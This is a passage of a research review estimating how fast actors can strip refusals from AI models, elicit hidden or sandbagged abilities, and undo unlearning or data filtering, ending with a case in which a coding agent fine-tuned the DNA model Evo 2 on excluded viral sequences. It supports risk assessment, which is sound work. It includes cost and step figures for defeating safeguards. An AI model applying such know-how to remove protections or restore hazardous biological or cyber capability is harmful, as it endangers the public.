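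Multiple-choice questions can miss damage that appears in longer answers. Dombrowski and colleagues asked their fine-tuned models harmless trivia questions instead, and a grader rated the answers 10 to 30 percentage points worse than those of the original models. The loss was smaller in larger models. A technique that edits the weights directly, without training, caused hardly any loss.

Hossain and colleagues found that without the 10% limit, the settings that made one model most compliant also cut its accuracy on the general test from 59% to 18%. With the limit, they could still make every model comply. An attacker who checks the results can therefore avoid most of this loss of accuracy by running a few more trials.

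Some evidence also suggests that training models to refuse reduces their ability. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that adding safety training to models built for step-by-step reasoning reduced their average accuracy by 7% with one set of training data and 31% with another. Removing refusals might restore some of the lost accuracy, but the experiment only tested adding them, and an attacker's fine-tuning doesn't simply reverse the developer's training.

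Removing refusals can have side effects that ability tests don't capture. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, independent researcher Fafuła (2026) had two models and their altered versions predict whether Warsaw shares would rise or fall, a task that no model refused. The altered versions followed instructions about as well as the originals but predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for one model and 7.4 for the other. An over-optimistic model might be worse at warning a user that a plan will fail, but Fafuła didn't test that, and two models are too few to show how general the effect is.

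### Closed models

The provider of a closed model can screen fine-tuning data and close accounts, though researchers have found the screening imperfect.

Henderson and colleagues argued in January 2024 that a closed model with a fine-tuning service is about as risky as an open one, because its guardrails were just as easy and cheap to remove. That was a fair reading of their experiment, but it leaves out how long the actor can keep using the modified model. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News, the company banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

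An estimate for a closed model therefore also needs to include how long the provider takes to notice. If an actor needs a modified model's help for three weeks and the provider usually closes such accounts within one week, the speed of the modification hardly matters.

### Testing a version that doesn't refuse

An actor who has a model's weights needs minutes to days to stop it from refusing tasks it can already do. The hobbyist from the previous section, using a small open-weight model, would finish within two days, allowing an hour and a half for the download, seven hours for 40 trials and a day to compare the results. Larger models need more hardware, but not much more time. Dombrowski and colleagues altered the 405-billion-parameter Llama on eight H100 chips, which together cost $20 an hour at the price assumed earlier.

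For nearly every actor who can run the model, the probability *p* of removing its refusals by time *t* rises close to 1 within days. Refusals therefore barely affect a long-term estimate, so an evaluator should test a helpful-only version of the model, one that no longer refuses.

Leaving refusals in place during testing can hide a model's dangerous capabilities. Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied each model's accuracy on hazardous questions by the share of dangerous requests it complied with. For most of the original models, the product stayed below 0.05 regardless of size, because the larger models knew more but also refused reliably. After the refusals were removed, the product rose steadily with model size. A developer who tested only the original versions would have seen little difference in danger between a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 405 billion.

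In mid-2025 the same researchers found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI did test gpt-oss this way, using what it called anti-refusal training.

The helpful-only version has to keep the original model's general ability. If the evaluator's own fine-tuning makes answers 30 points worse, the test will understate what a more careful attacker could get from the model. A developer can avoid this by keeping a copy of the model from before refusal training. An outside evaluator, who has only the released weights, should measure general ability before and after fine-tuning and try again if it has dropped.

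A high compliance score also doesn't show that a model has a dangerous ability, because an answer can be specific and convincing but wrong. Tech Against Terrorism gave Llama 3.1 8B a safety score of 97 out of 100 and an altered version about 3, but according to CBS News, its benchmark measures whether a model provides what someone asked for, "not whether a person could act on it".

Removing a model's refusals does not give it new knowledge. The smallest Llama that Dombrowski and colleagues tested still answered only slightly more than half of the hazardous-biology questions correctly after its refusals were removed, on a test where guessing would get a quarter right.

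## How fast latent capabilities can be brought out

A model that no longer refuses may still have abilities its testers never see, as with the chess model that played well only when given a tournament record. How quickly someone can bring out an ability depends first on whether the model has it.

### Where eliciting ends and adding begins

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as everything it can practically produce within a finite budget of attempts, search and training. They classify training as elicitation if it makes something in that set more likely, and as capability creation if it enlarges the set. Capability creation is close to what earlier sections called capability addition.

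"Practically" matters because a language model assigns a nonzero probability to almost every string of text. A model trained without any chess data could in principle output a perfect game by chance, but sampling until that happened would take far too long.

The type of training doesn't settle which side of the line a change falls on. People often describe imitation as copying and reinforcement learning as discovery. Li and Liu object that an expert's examples can carry knowledge the model never had, while RL may only make the model do more often what it already did occasionally. They illustrate this with the usual form of RL, which penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. For two answers *a* and *b* to the same question, the ideal result of training is

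log(*q*ₐ / *q*ᵦ) = log(*p*ₐ / *p*ᵦ) + (*R*ₐ − *R*ᵦ) / *β*.

Here *p* is an answer's probability before training, *q* its probability afterwards, *R* its score, and *β* the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the model gives the right answer 1% of the time and one particular wrong answer 99% of the time. The first term on the right is then about −4.6 (in natural logarithms), so the right answer becomes the more common one once its score advantage divided by *β* exceeds 4.6. If the right answer appeared only once in a million attempts, the threshold would be 13.8, so an answer 10,000 times rarer needs a ratio only three times as large. Because a modest increase in this ratio can turn a rare answer into the usual one, a test score can jump during RL even though the model has acquired nothing new.

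Real training falls short of this ideal because it can only reward attempts the model makes. The RL budget worked out earlier covered 940 tasks with 16 attempts at each. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts would succeed at least once on about 140 of the tasks (15%), which gives the training plenty of successes to reinforce. With a success rate of one in a million, the chance of any success in the whole run is about 1.5%.

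Li and Liu place some abilities behind a barrier, a category between rare and absent, because the model can reach them only through a series of unlikely steps. For example, if a chess position has a forced win in five moves and the model finds each move one time in ten, it plays the whole sequence once in 100,000 attempts. If a program checks each move and lets the model retry from the same position, the win takes about 50 tries at single moves on average. Evaluators usually count this kind of scaffolding as elicitation, but Li and Liu put it near the boundary with creation because the checking comes from outside the model. The label matters less to an estimate than whether the actor has such a checker, and no one has one for many subjects other than chess.

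### What repeated attempts can and can't establish

The practical test of whether an ability is within reach is to let the model try many times before any training. A model that succeeds 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 100 independent attempts with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

and in 300 attempts with probability 95%. If fine-tuning then raises its success rate on a single attempt to 90%, the training has mostly made an existing ability reliable. Someone who can recognise a correct answer might not bother with the training at all, since generating 300 answers and keeping the one that works has the same effect.

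The test shows little when a model can succeed by luck. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions has a 94% chance of getting any given question right at least once in ten attempts. An average can also mislead. A 1% success rate over 100 tasks may mean that the model has a small chance on every task, or that it always solves one and never solves the other 99, in which case more attempts don't help.

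Failures are harder to interpret than successes. A model with a true success rate of 1% will fail 100 times in a row 37% of the time. After *n* attempts with no successes, a tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*, or 3% for 100 attempts. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 at that confidence takes about 30,000 attempts, which is affordable for short written questions but very expensive for tasks that take an agent hours.

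Even 30,000 failures are evidence only about the model with that prompt and those tools. The chess model could lose 30,000 games in ordinary conversation and still play well when prompted with a tournament record. No finite series of failures can prove that an ability is absent, and Li and Liu stress that whether an ability can be reached depends on the budget as well as the model. A skill that appears once in 50,000 attempts is latent for a state that can make a million attempts, but effectively absent for a hobbyist who can make only 100.

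### Measuring how much the model learned

Evaluators can test a model before training by having it attempt a task repeatedly. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that they can calculate from the training itself. It counts, in bits, how much of what the model learned from the training examples also helps it with new ones.

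The calculation starts with the model's surprise at each answer. If the model gave the correct answer a probability of one half, its surprise is one bit. At a probability of one quarter it is two bits, and at near certainty almost nothing. The evaluator records the surprise ℓ at each training example just before the model learns from it, adds these up over all *n* examples, and subtracts the surprise that would remain if the finished model met *n* new examples:

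EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*,

where *L* is the finished model's average surprise at an example it hasn't seen. EDL stands for excess description length.

Two hypothetical models both start by guessing among four options, with a surprise of two bits per question, and both end at 0.2 bits after 1,000 examples. The first learns what the task is from one example, drops to 0.2 bits and stays there, so its EDL is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 bits. The second improves by the same small amount with each example, so its excess surprise averages 0.9 bits and its EDL is about 900 bits. A tester who measured only accuracy before and after training would see the same improvement in both.

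A single example can be enough to bring out a latent capability because it may show the model which of several things it can already do is wanted. Donoway and colleagues use the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct replies. One sample answer is enough to show a model that can already add which kind of reply is wanted, but it wouldn't teach a model arithmetic.

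The growth of EDL also helps distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one. When fine-tuning elicits an ability, each further example adds less to EDL than the one before. When it teaches one, each example may add more at first, because the model needs to learn many separate pieces before it can handle new cases. If good opening play required knowing 50 openings and each training game showed one at random, the model would need about 225 games on average to see them all.

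Training a model on randomly assigned answers gives an EDL of about zero, however thoroughly the model memorises them, so memorisation doesn't inflate the measure. But EDL can rise when a model learns only the format of the answers, such as that each should be a single letter. This appears as a burst of early learning, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the reply that contains the answer.

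The measure has limits as a way to estimate how fast an attacker could work. It depends on the training method, so figures from two laboratories may not be comparable. The theory covers training on examples and does not yet extend to RL. The evaluator also has to fine-tune the model on correct examples first, and in a dangerous field those examples may be hard to get.

### How few examples and parameters it takes

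*Bits That Count*, the companion experimental paper, applied EDL to several model families on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a single example containing a few bits of information was enough to unlock a large fraction of a model's best performance. Teaching a model to perform at a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

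One of these experiments comes close to showing cause and effect. Donoway and colleagues report that they taught a model a skill in one form, such as multiplication written with symbols, and then fine-tuned it on a related task that it would otherwise have had to be taught. The earlier training cut the information needed for the second task by a factor of about 10 to 100. Harmless training can therefore make a later modification much quicker. For instance, a developer that improves a model's general programming ability may also reduce the number of examples an attacker would need to make it write attack code.

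*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures elicitation by the number of parameters trained instead of the number of examples used. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training between a thousand and some tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of the gap. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 10,000 is about one in 800,000, and at two bytes each they would fit in a 20-kilobyte file.

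Such a small change is easy to store and pass on, but making it doesn't take proportionally little compute, because the computer still has to run the whole model on every training example to work out how those few parameters should change. Training so few parameters may also still require many examples. The result does suggest that the abilities were largely in place before fine-tuning, since a 20-kilobyte file has little room for new knowledge.

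### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

A search for hidden abilities is hard to judge unless the researchers know which abilities the model has. Several groups have therefore hidden an ability themselves and then tried to recover it.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) describes models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to copy the poor answers of one with 1 billion. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations restored most of its coding ability without the password, and so did RL. Because RL needs no demonstrations, an actor who can't program well may be able to recover a model's programming skill.

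*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) compared a wider range of recovery methods on password-locked models and on a "circuit-broken" version designed to be harder to unlock, in which training also altered the model's internal activity when the password was absent. Fine-tuning worked best. Putting worked examples in the prompt or writing the opening words of the model's answer was moderately effective. Activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs, was ineffective.

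Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, tested the same kinds of locked model, as well as four ordinary models instructed to answer wrongly. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. They fine-tuned the instructed models on four correct demonstrations and repeated each experiment five times. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test rose from 24% to an average of 68% for Mistral-24B, and from 27% to 64% for Qwen3-32B.

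With four demonstrations, Qwen's results varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. With 16, the average rose to 74% and the standard deviation fell to 2 points. The extra examples improved reliability more than average performance, which matters for an estimate stated as a probability. An actor with time for only one run might well get a poor result with four examples but would nearly always succeed with 16.

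Prompting was less predictable than fine-tuning. Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised Qwen's score from 27% to 73%, a better result than fine-tuning on four examples, but lowered Mistral's from 24% to 16%.

The results were more complicated for the models with trained-in locks. Niyigaba and colleagues tested two versions of Mistral, a base model and one trained to follow instructions, and measured the following accuracies without the password.

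| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
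| Niyigaba and colleagues' method | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

On the password-locked base model, putting examples in the prompt scored 58%, compared with 28% for full fine-tuning. On the circuit-broken base model, full fine-tuning scored 58% and examples in the prompt scored 27%. A tester who had tried only noise on the circuit-broken model would have measured a score of zero.

Fine-tuning did poorly on the password-locked models, which seems to conflict with the two earlier studies. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, since Niyigaba and colleagues focused on recovery from very few demonstrations. Their method compares the model's internal activity when it answers honestly and when it underperforms, identifies the components whose connections weaken most, and trains small adjustments to only those components. It outperformed the other weight-changing methods on three of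 the four locked models.

No method worked best in every case, so an evaluator has to try several and report the best result. How hard the evaluator should try depends on the adversary. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that judging whether an evaluator's efforts match what people could later achieve comes down to comparing the two groups' labour and skills. It also explains that developers like to prompt a helpful-only model because they can reuse it to test many capabilities, whereas they would have to repeat fine-tuning for each dangerous task. An attacker who cares about only one task doesn't have that reason to avoid fine-tuning.

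### Why natural latent abilities may behave differently

The experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it is, because a deliberately hidden ability is already complete. The model could write good code before the researchers locked it, and the lock mostly controls when that code appears. A naturally latent ability may exist only in pieces that the model has never combined. For example, a model might know what each laboratory instrument does and have read many procedures, but never have planned an experiment from start to finish. A few demonstrations can remove a lock, but they may not teach the model to combine the pieces.

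The researchers also knew what they were looking for. They had correct demonstrations, and they could use the password to measure the model's full performance and calculate how much of it each method had recovered. An evaluator of an ordinary model has no password, so if fine-tuning raises a score from 20% to 50%, the evaluator can't tell whether the model's full performance is 55% or 95%.

In other ways, hidden abilities may be harder to recover. Researchers trained the circuit-broken models specifically to resist elicitation. A model that plays chess badly because of an unhelpful prompt has had no such training, and the right prompt may be enough. The experiments in *Stress-testing capability elicitation by training*, a post about the password-locked models, target models that intentionally give poor answers and could easily give better ones. The post claims only "some relevance" to models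 that underperform for other reasons.

Most published accuracies are also for multiple-choice questions, so they are weak evidence that the same methods would recover the ability to carry out a long project.

### What eight GPU-hours did for a cyber agent

A study of an ordinary model, with nothing hidden, better shows what a small budget can achieve. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, 2025) tested how far an adversary could improve an agent with eight hours on one H100 chip, or the equivalent on several. This cost less than $36 at the cloud prices they used. They allowed no outside help, such as expert examples or a stronger model, so any gain came from what the model could already do and from feedback on whether it had succeeded.

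The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight programming model, with existing scaffolding. It attempted capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player must find a hidden piece of text by breaking a code, analysing a program or exploiting a flaw. Its main test was InterCode CTF, a set of tasks from a competition for high school students. Wei and colleagues removed 10 unsolvable tasks and split the rest into 54 for development and 36 for the final test.

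They tried five ways of improving the agent:

- Letting it attempt each task repeatedly from the beginning.
- Allowing more rounds of action and feedback within one attempt.
- Having the model rewrite the task prompt after each failure, based on what had gone wrong.
- Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts at the development tasks.
- Having the model redesign the workflow in its scaffolding and keeping the versions that scored best.

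The unimproved agent solved 58% of the test tasks on a single attempt. Rewriting the prompt, the best of the five methods, raised that by more than 40% in relative terms within the budget, to a little over 81%.

Much of that gain comes from counting differently. The 58% is the agent's success rate on one attempt, whereas the higher figure counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. With prompt rewriting, the number of unsolved tasks fell from about 16 to 6.7 after ten rounds. With repeated attempts and no rewriting, it fell from about 15 to 7.3. Rewriting was more efficient, but most of the improvement came from trying again.

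The results for plain repetition also show why the 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ calculation can overstate the benefit of repeated attempts. If all 36 tasks had been equally difficult, with a 58% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts would have left practically none unsolved, but seven remained. The agent solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so extra attempts helped only with the tasks in between.

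An attacker analysing a copy of a program on his own computer can retry as often as he likes, but one guessing passwords on a live server may find the account locked after a few failures. Wei and colleagues therefore also measured performance on a single attempt. Allowing more rounds of action helped up to about 40 rounds, which used 2.5 of the eight GPU-hours, and had no effect beyond that.

Fine-tuning also helped on single attempts. One pass through the development tasks gave 33 successful attempts, and a model trained on only those did consistently better on the test tasks than the original. Training for longer made its solutions less varied, which reduced the benefit of trying repeatedly. Collecting the attempts, training the model and running the final test took 7.1 GPU-hours in total, or roughly an hour on the 4 to 16 chips that Wei and colleagues used. This figure excludes the experiments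 an attacker would need to find settings that work, which they note can use a lot of computing.

This is elicitation in Li and Liu's sense, because the model learned only from its own solutions and training made it produce them more reliably. The training worked because success on a capture-the-flag task can be checked immediately and without error. Wei and colleagues consider cybersecurity unusually open to this kind of improvement, both because of this feedback and because successful attacks can pay for the computing.

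They also expect real adversaries to do better than their agent did, since attackers can add a web browser, study the failures themselves or use RL. The study probably underestimates what $36 can achieve on easy tasks.

The paper's results on difficult tasks are much less alarming. On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from four competitions, the agent solved an average of 2.6 in a single attempt. On 200 challenges from a New York University competition, it solved 6.5. Tripling the number of rounds from 10 to 30 raised the number solved on the university set only from 5.1 to 6.8. Far fewer attempts ran out of rounds, but many more ended because the agent's output no longer followed the format its scaffolding could read.

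### Why a larger budget can buy less

OpenAI spent far more training gpt-oss for cyber tasks and found little gain. The two results are compatible, and at least three differences could explain the gap.

The measured gain from training depends partly on the baseline. Wei and colleagues started from a score on a single attempt. They note that OpenAI's evaluation of earlier models, o3 and o4-mini, counted a success in any of 12 attempts. A baseline of that kind already includes the gain from repeated attempts, so training has to raise the score in some other way.

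The starting models differed as well. OpenAI had used RL to train gpt-oss to reason at length and use tools before any cyber training began. Some of the behavior Wei and colleagues elicited from Qwen, such as keeping to a useful line of attack over many steps, may already have been routine for gpt-oss. If a developer elicits a model's abilities thoroughly before release, there is less for others to elicit afterwards, but the released model is more capable from the first day.

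Task difficulty may matter most, since a model learns little from tasks on which every attempt fails. Qwen produced 33 successes on 54 development tasks written for high school students. At its success rate on Cybench, one pass through all 40 challenges would have produced two or three successes. On tasks that hard, adding chips mainly produces more failures, unless developers also add easier tasks that lead up to the hard ones or examples from another source.

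These explanations are conjectures. A direct test would apply Wei and colleagues' five methods to gpt-oss on the same 36 tasks, and allow both models the same number of attempts before and after using the methods.

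## How fast missing knowledge and skill can be added

A few example games can bring out chess skill that a model already has, but if the model has never seen the rules, someone has to supply them. Collecting missing information usually takes longer than training a model on it. The information may be scattered across thousands of papers, kept in a company's private records or known only to a few specialists. Some of it may not exist until somebody runs the experiments.

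How much knowledge an actor has to supply depends on why the model lacks it. Casper and colleagues note that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training. A developer that wants to release a model without some of that knowledge can leave the relevant text out of pre-training, or train the finished model to stop using what it has learned, which researchers call unlearning. Both models may get the same low score on a test, but unlearning is much quicker to undo.

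### Unlearning mostly hides knowledge

It is hard to test whether unlearning has deleted a fact, because if researchers retrain the model on the fact and it then answers correctly, they may have taught it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by splitting the facts into two unrelated groups. They applied unlearning to both groups, retrained the model on one and tested it on the other. A model can't work out from the dates of other events whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If it can answer that question after this retraining, the answer must still have been in its weights.

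They used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and three unlearning methods, retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157 others. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts the model had learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. This slightly overstates the recovery, because a model can get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 80%, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of about 70%, and the model's margin above guessing would be about 83% of the original model's.

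The result was different for invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning just before the test. Two of the three methods brought the recovery rate below 35%, not far above guessing. Facts learned in a short fine-tuning run may be easier to remove than facts learned in pre-training, although this was only one dataset. A developer that tests an unlearning method on recently taught facts could therefore overestimate how well it removes knowledge from pre-training.

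The test can show that facts remain in the weights but not that they are gone, since a method that hid each fact separately might pass it. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because practising one part of the skill helps with the rest.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how little retraining an attacker needs to restore knowledge that unlearning has removed. They applied eight unlearning methods to another 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The original model scored 70%, and the best version from each unlearning method scored between 24% and 32%, close to chance.

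Che and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on at most 128 examples for at most 16 steps. This could bring back more than 30 percentage points for every unlearning method that had left the model generally useful. A single step on 64 examples brought back more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. So few steps take minutes at most to compute. An evaluator who tried only prompts would have thought the unlearning worked, because the best of five prompting attacks left every model at 39% or below.

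### Defences designed to survive fine-tuning

One of the eight methods, TAR, held up better. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Tamirisa and colleagues, introduced TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks achieve less. The paper reported that TAR was the first method to withstand the paper's own adversarial tests.

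In the tests by Che and colleagues, only one of nine fine-tuning attacks on TAR regained more than 10 points. But TAR had also damaged the model, which scored 1.2 out of 10 on a test of conversation and long answers, compared with 7.8 for the original. Its writing was often not fluent. Such a model would be of little use to attackers or ordinary users.

Qi, Wei and colleagues retested TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). According to GovAI, they got around both TAR and a similar defence, RepNoise, by slightly changing the attack's settings. Deeb and Roger also recovered knowledge from a model protected with RepNoise after trying a wide range of settings.

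O'Brien and colleagues report that Tamirisa and colleagues tested attacks of up to 500 training steps, while the retest used up to 1,000. Some of the retest's runs were much longer than a successful attack required, so the different settings seem to have mattered more than the extra training. An attacker can keep trying settings until one works, so a developer who tests a defence against a fixed set of attacks learns only how it performs against those. Hossain and colleagues note that researchers have proposed dozens of defences in the past several years, and each needs the same kind of retest.

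### Knowledge the model never had

O'Brien and colleagues tried leaving the knowledge out of the training data. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the data. Their stronger filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list related to hazardous biology, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A weaker version used a small classifier to put some harmless documents back in the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

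The unfiltered model scored 43% on WMDP-Bio questions chosen so that the options alone didn't give away the answer. The filtered models scored 34% to 35%, compared with 25% for guessing, and did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The filtered models were therefore missing a modest amount of knowledge, worth about nine percentage points, and even the unfiltered model did not know much biology.

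Circuit-breaking is a method that disrupts a finished model's internal activity on hazardous topics. Models protected this way quickly regained their biology knowledge when trained further on ordinary encyclopedia text, while models trained on filtered data did not improve. Training on unrelated text can accidentally restore suppressed knowledge, but it can't supply missing facts that the text doesn't contain.

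O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models resisted this training, which was more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences could withstand. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result as the amount of training it takes to recover the lost performance. The two accounts disagree on whether 305 million tokens is enough for an attacker or only a lower limit on what an attacker needs.

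The computing is cheap under either interpretation. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run takes about ten hours on an H200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100, and costs $50. The cost formula given earlier produces a similar figure, about nine H100-hours. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a different attack might work better than theirs.

Instead of training the model, an attacker can paste the missing information into a prompt. Adding circuit-breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little in such cases, since anyone who can find the passage can read it. This argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a long project, where the user may not know which passages to look for.

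Filtering also doesn't seem to prevent every kind of unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found it was not consistently harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that a model can learn only from a few documents, but not for a willingness to comply, which requires no particular knowledge.

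Several developers, including OpenAI for gpt-oss, say they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that had explained precisely what it removed or how well the filter worked. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. A developer therefore can't be sure that its filter removed everything that contributes to a dangerous capability.

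### What the 2026 experiments add

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression during pre-training. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1 billion parameters. They set aside the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in reverse on some of those documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text.

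They then counted how many tokens of medical writing each model needed before it could predict new medical writing as well as an unfiltered model. At 1 billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens. Adding unlearning after training raised this only to 0.15 million, but suppression during pre-training raised it to 2.09 million, about 20 times the figure for filtering alone. In the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, the advantage was only threefold.

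A factor of 20 doesn't help much when the starting figure is so small. At the chip speed assumed earlier, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 32 seconds, compared with under two seconds on 0.10 million. If the factor keeps growing with model size, it could become important, but Glarou and Jaggi tested only four sizes, all tiny by current standards.

Their measure may also make recovery look more complete than it is, because a model can get better at predicting medical writing by picking up its vocabulary and style. Glarou and Jaggi continued training the suppressed model well beyond the point where it matched the unfiltered one at prediction, and it still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone. This may partly explain why their token counts are so much lower than those of O'Brien and colleagues, who tested whether models could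 answer questions.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, studied protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger models lost more of their ability on viral proteins, while performance on other proteins hardly changed. In the largest model, one family of viruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the loss in prediction, so the average loss is a poor guide to the loss for most other families.

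Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance at every model size. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this took 12 to 20 H100-hours and cost $47 to $79. The 650-million-parameter model needed between a sixth and a third as much computing. Most of that difference is probably because larger models take more computing to train per token, since both models needed roughly a billion tokens to recover. Maiwald and colleagues had exactly the data that the filter had removed, which is the best case for an attacker.

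The table collects the relearning results. Token and step counts for Maiwald and colleagues follow from their reported computing and batch size.

| Source | What the model lacked | Steps | Training material | Ability recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | Unlearned facts | Up to 6 passes through the data | 628 facts | At least 88% |
| Che and colleagues | Unlearned biology | 1 | 64 examples | Over 25 points for 6 of 8 methods |
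| Che and colleagues | Unlearned biology | Up to 16 | Up to 128 examples | Over 30 of the 38 to 46 points lost |
| Che and colleagues | Biology suppressed with TAR | Up to 16 | Up to 128 examples | Over 10 points in 1 of 9 attacks |
| Qi, Wei and colleagues | Knowledge suppressed with TAR and similar defences | Up to 1,000 | Up to 50,000 examples | Enough to defeat the defences |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtered biology | 10,000 | 305 million tokens | Disputed: resisted, or recovered by the end |
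| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtered medicine | – | 0.10 million tokens | All, for predicting text |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtered and suppressed medicine | – | 2.09 million tokens | All, for predicting text |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Filtered viral proteins | About 3,000 to 5,000 | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | All, for predicting sequences |

The defences can't be ranked by token count, because the models and the tests of recovery differ too much. Comparisons within one study are more reliable. O'Brien and colleagues, like Glarou and Jaggi, found that intervening during pre-training held up better than unlearning, whether unlearning was used alone or added afterwards. The experiments also provide much less evidence about skill than about knowledge, and none tested how long it takes to teach a model to carry out a long task it has never managed.

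### The Evo 2 case

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained to continue DNA sequences letter by letter, much as a language model continues text. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include plants, humans and other animals, from the training data. Two research groups had already shown that fine-tuning could partly make up for this omission. GovAI tested whether someone with no background in biology could repeat one of those results with the help of a coding agent.

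Kamile Lukosiute, one of the three authors, had no experience in biology but had worked as an AI engineer. Over the weekend of 14 and 15 March 2026, she had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, prepare the data and run the fine-tuning. The work cost about $760 in chip rental and agent fees, and she spent most of the time waiting for the training to finish. The agent never refused or asked what the work was for.

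GovAI measured the result by perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next item in a sequence. It can be calculated from the average surprise in bits, the quantity used earlier to measure learning:

perplexity = 2^(average surprise).

Fine-tuning lowered the median perplexity on held-out viral sequences from 3.60 to 3.09. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when predicting the next letter of DNA, and ranges from 1 for a model that always predicts correctly with certainty to 4 for one that guesses evenly among the four letters. The drop is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the correct letter from 28% to 32%, compared with 25% for guessing.

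The improvement on held-out sequences was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). A difference at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if fine-tuning had no effect on new sequences, and researchers usually require one in twenty or less. Perplexity fell much further on the training sequences, from 3.61 to 2.44, but part of that gain may be memorisation. The held-out set was small, and Lukosiute stopped the training while the model was still improving, so a longer run might have produced a clearer result. The experiment is therefore better evidence that she could carry out the modification than of how much ability the model regained.

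It also doesn't show how much of the speed came from the agent. James Black, a biologist and co-author, took several weeks over the earlier version, but he didn't have some fine-tuning code for Evo 2 that other researchers published later and that Lukosiute's agent could adapt. GovAI acknowledges that separating the agent's effect from the code's would take a formal study with a control group. The authors' impression from the transcripts is that the agent did all the hard parts.

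The project had some trouble that a specialist might have avoided. The agent found and removed a faulty record from the data, but when Lukosiute had to restart on a new machine, it didn't remove the record again, and she didn't notice. Black later confirmed that the dataset was what it was supposed to be, but an actor working alone would have had nobody to check it.

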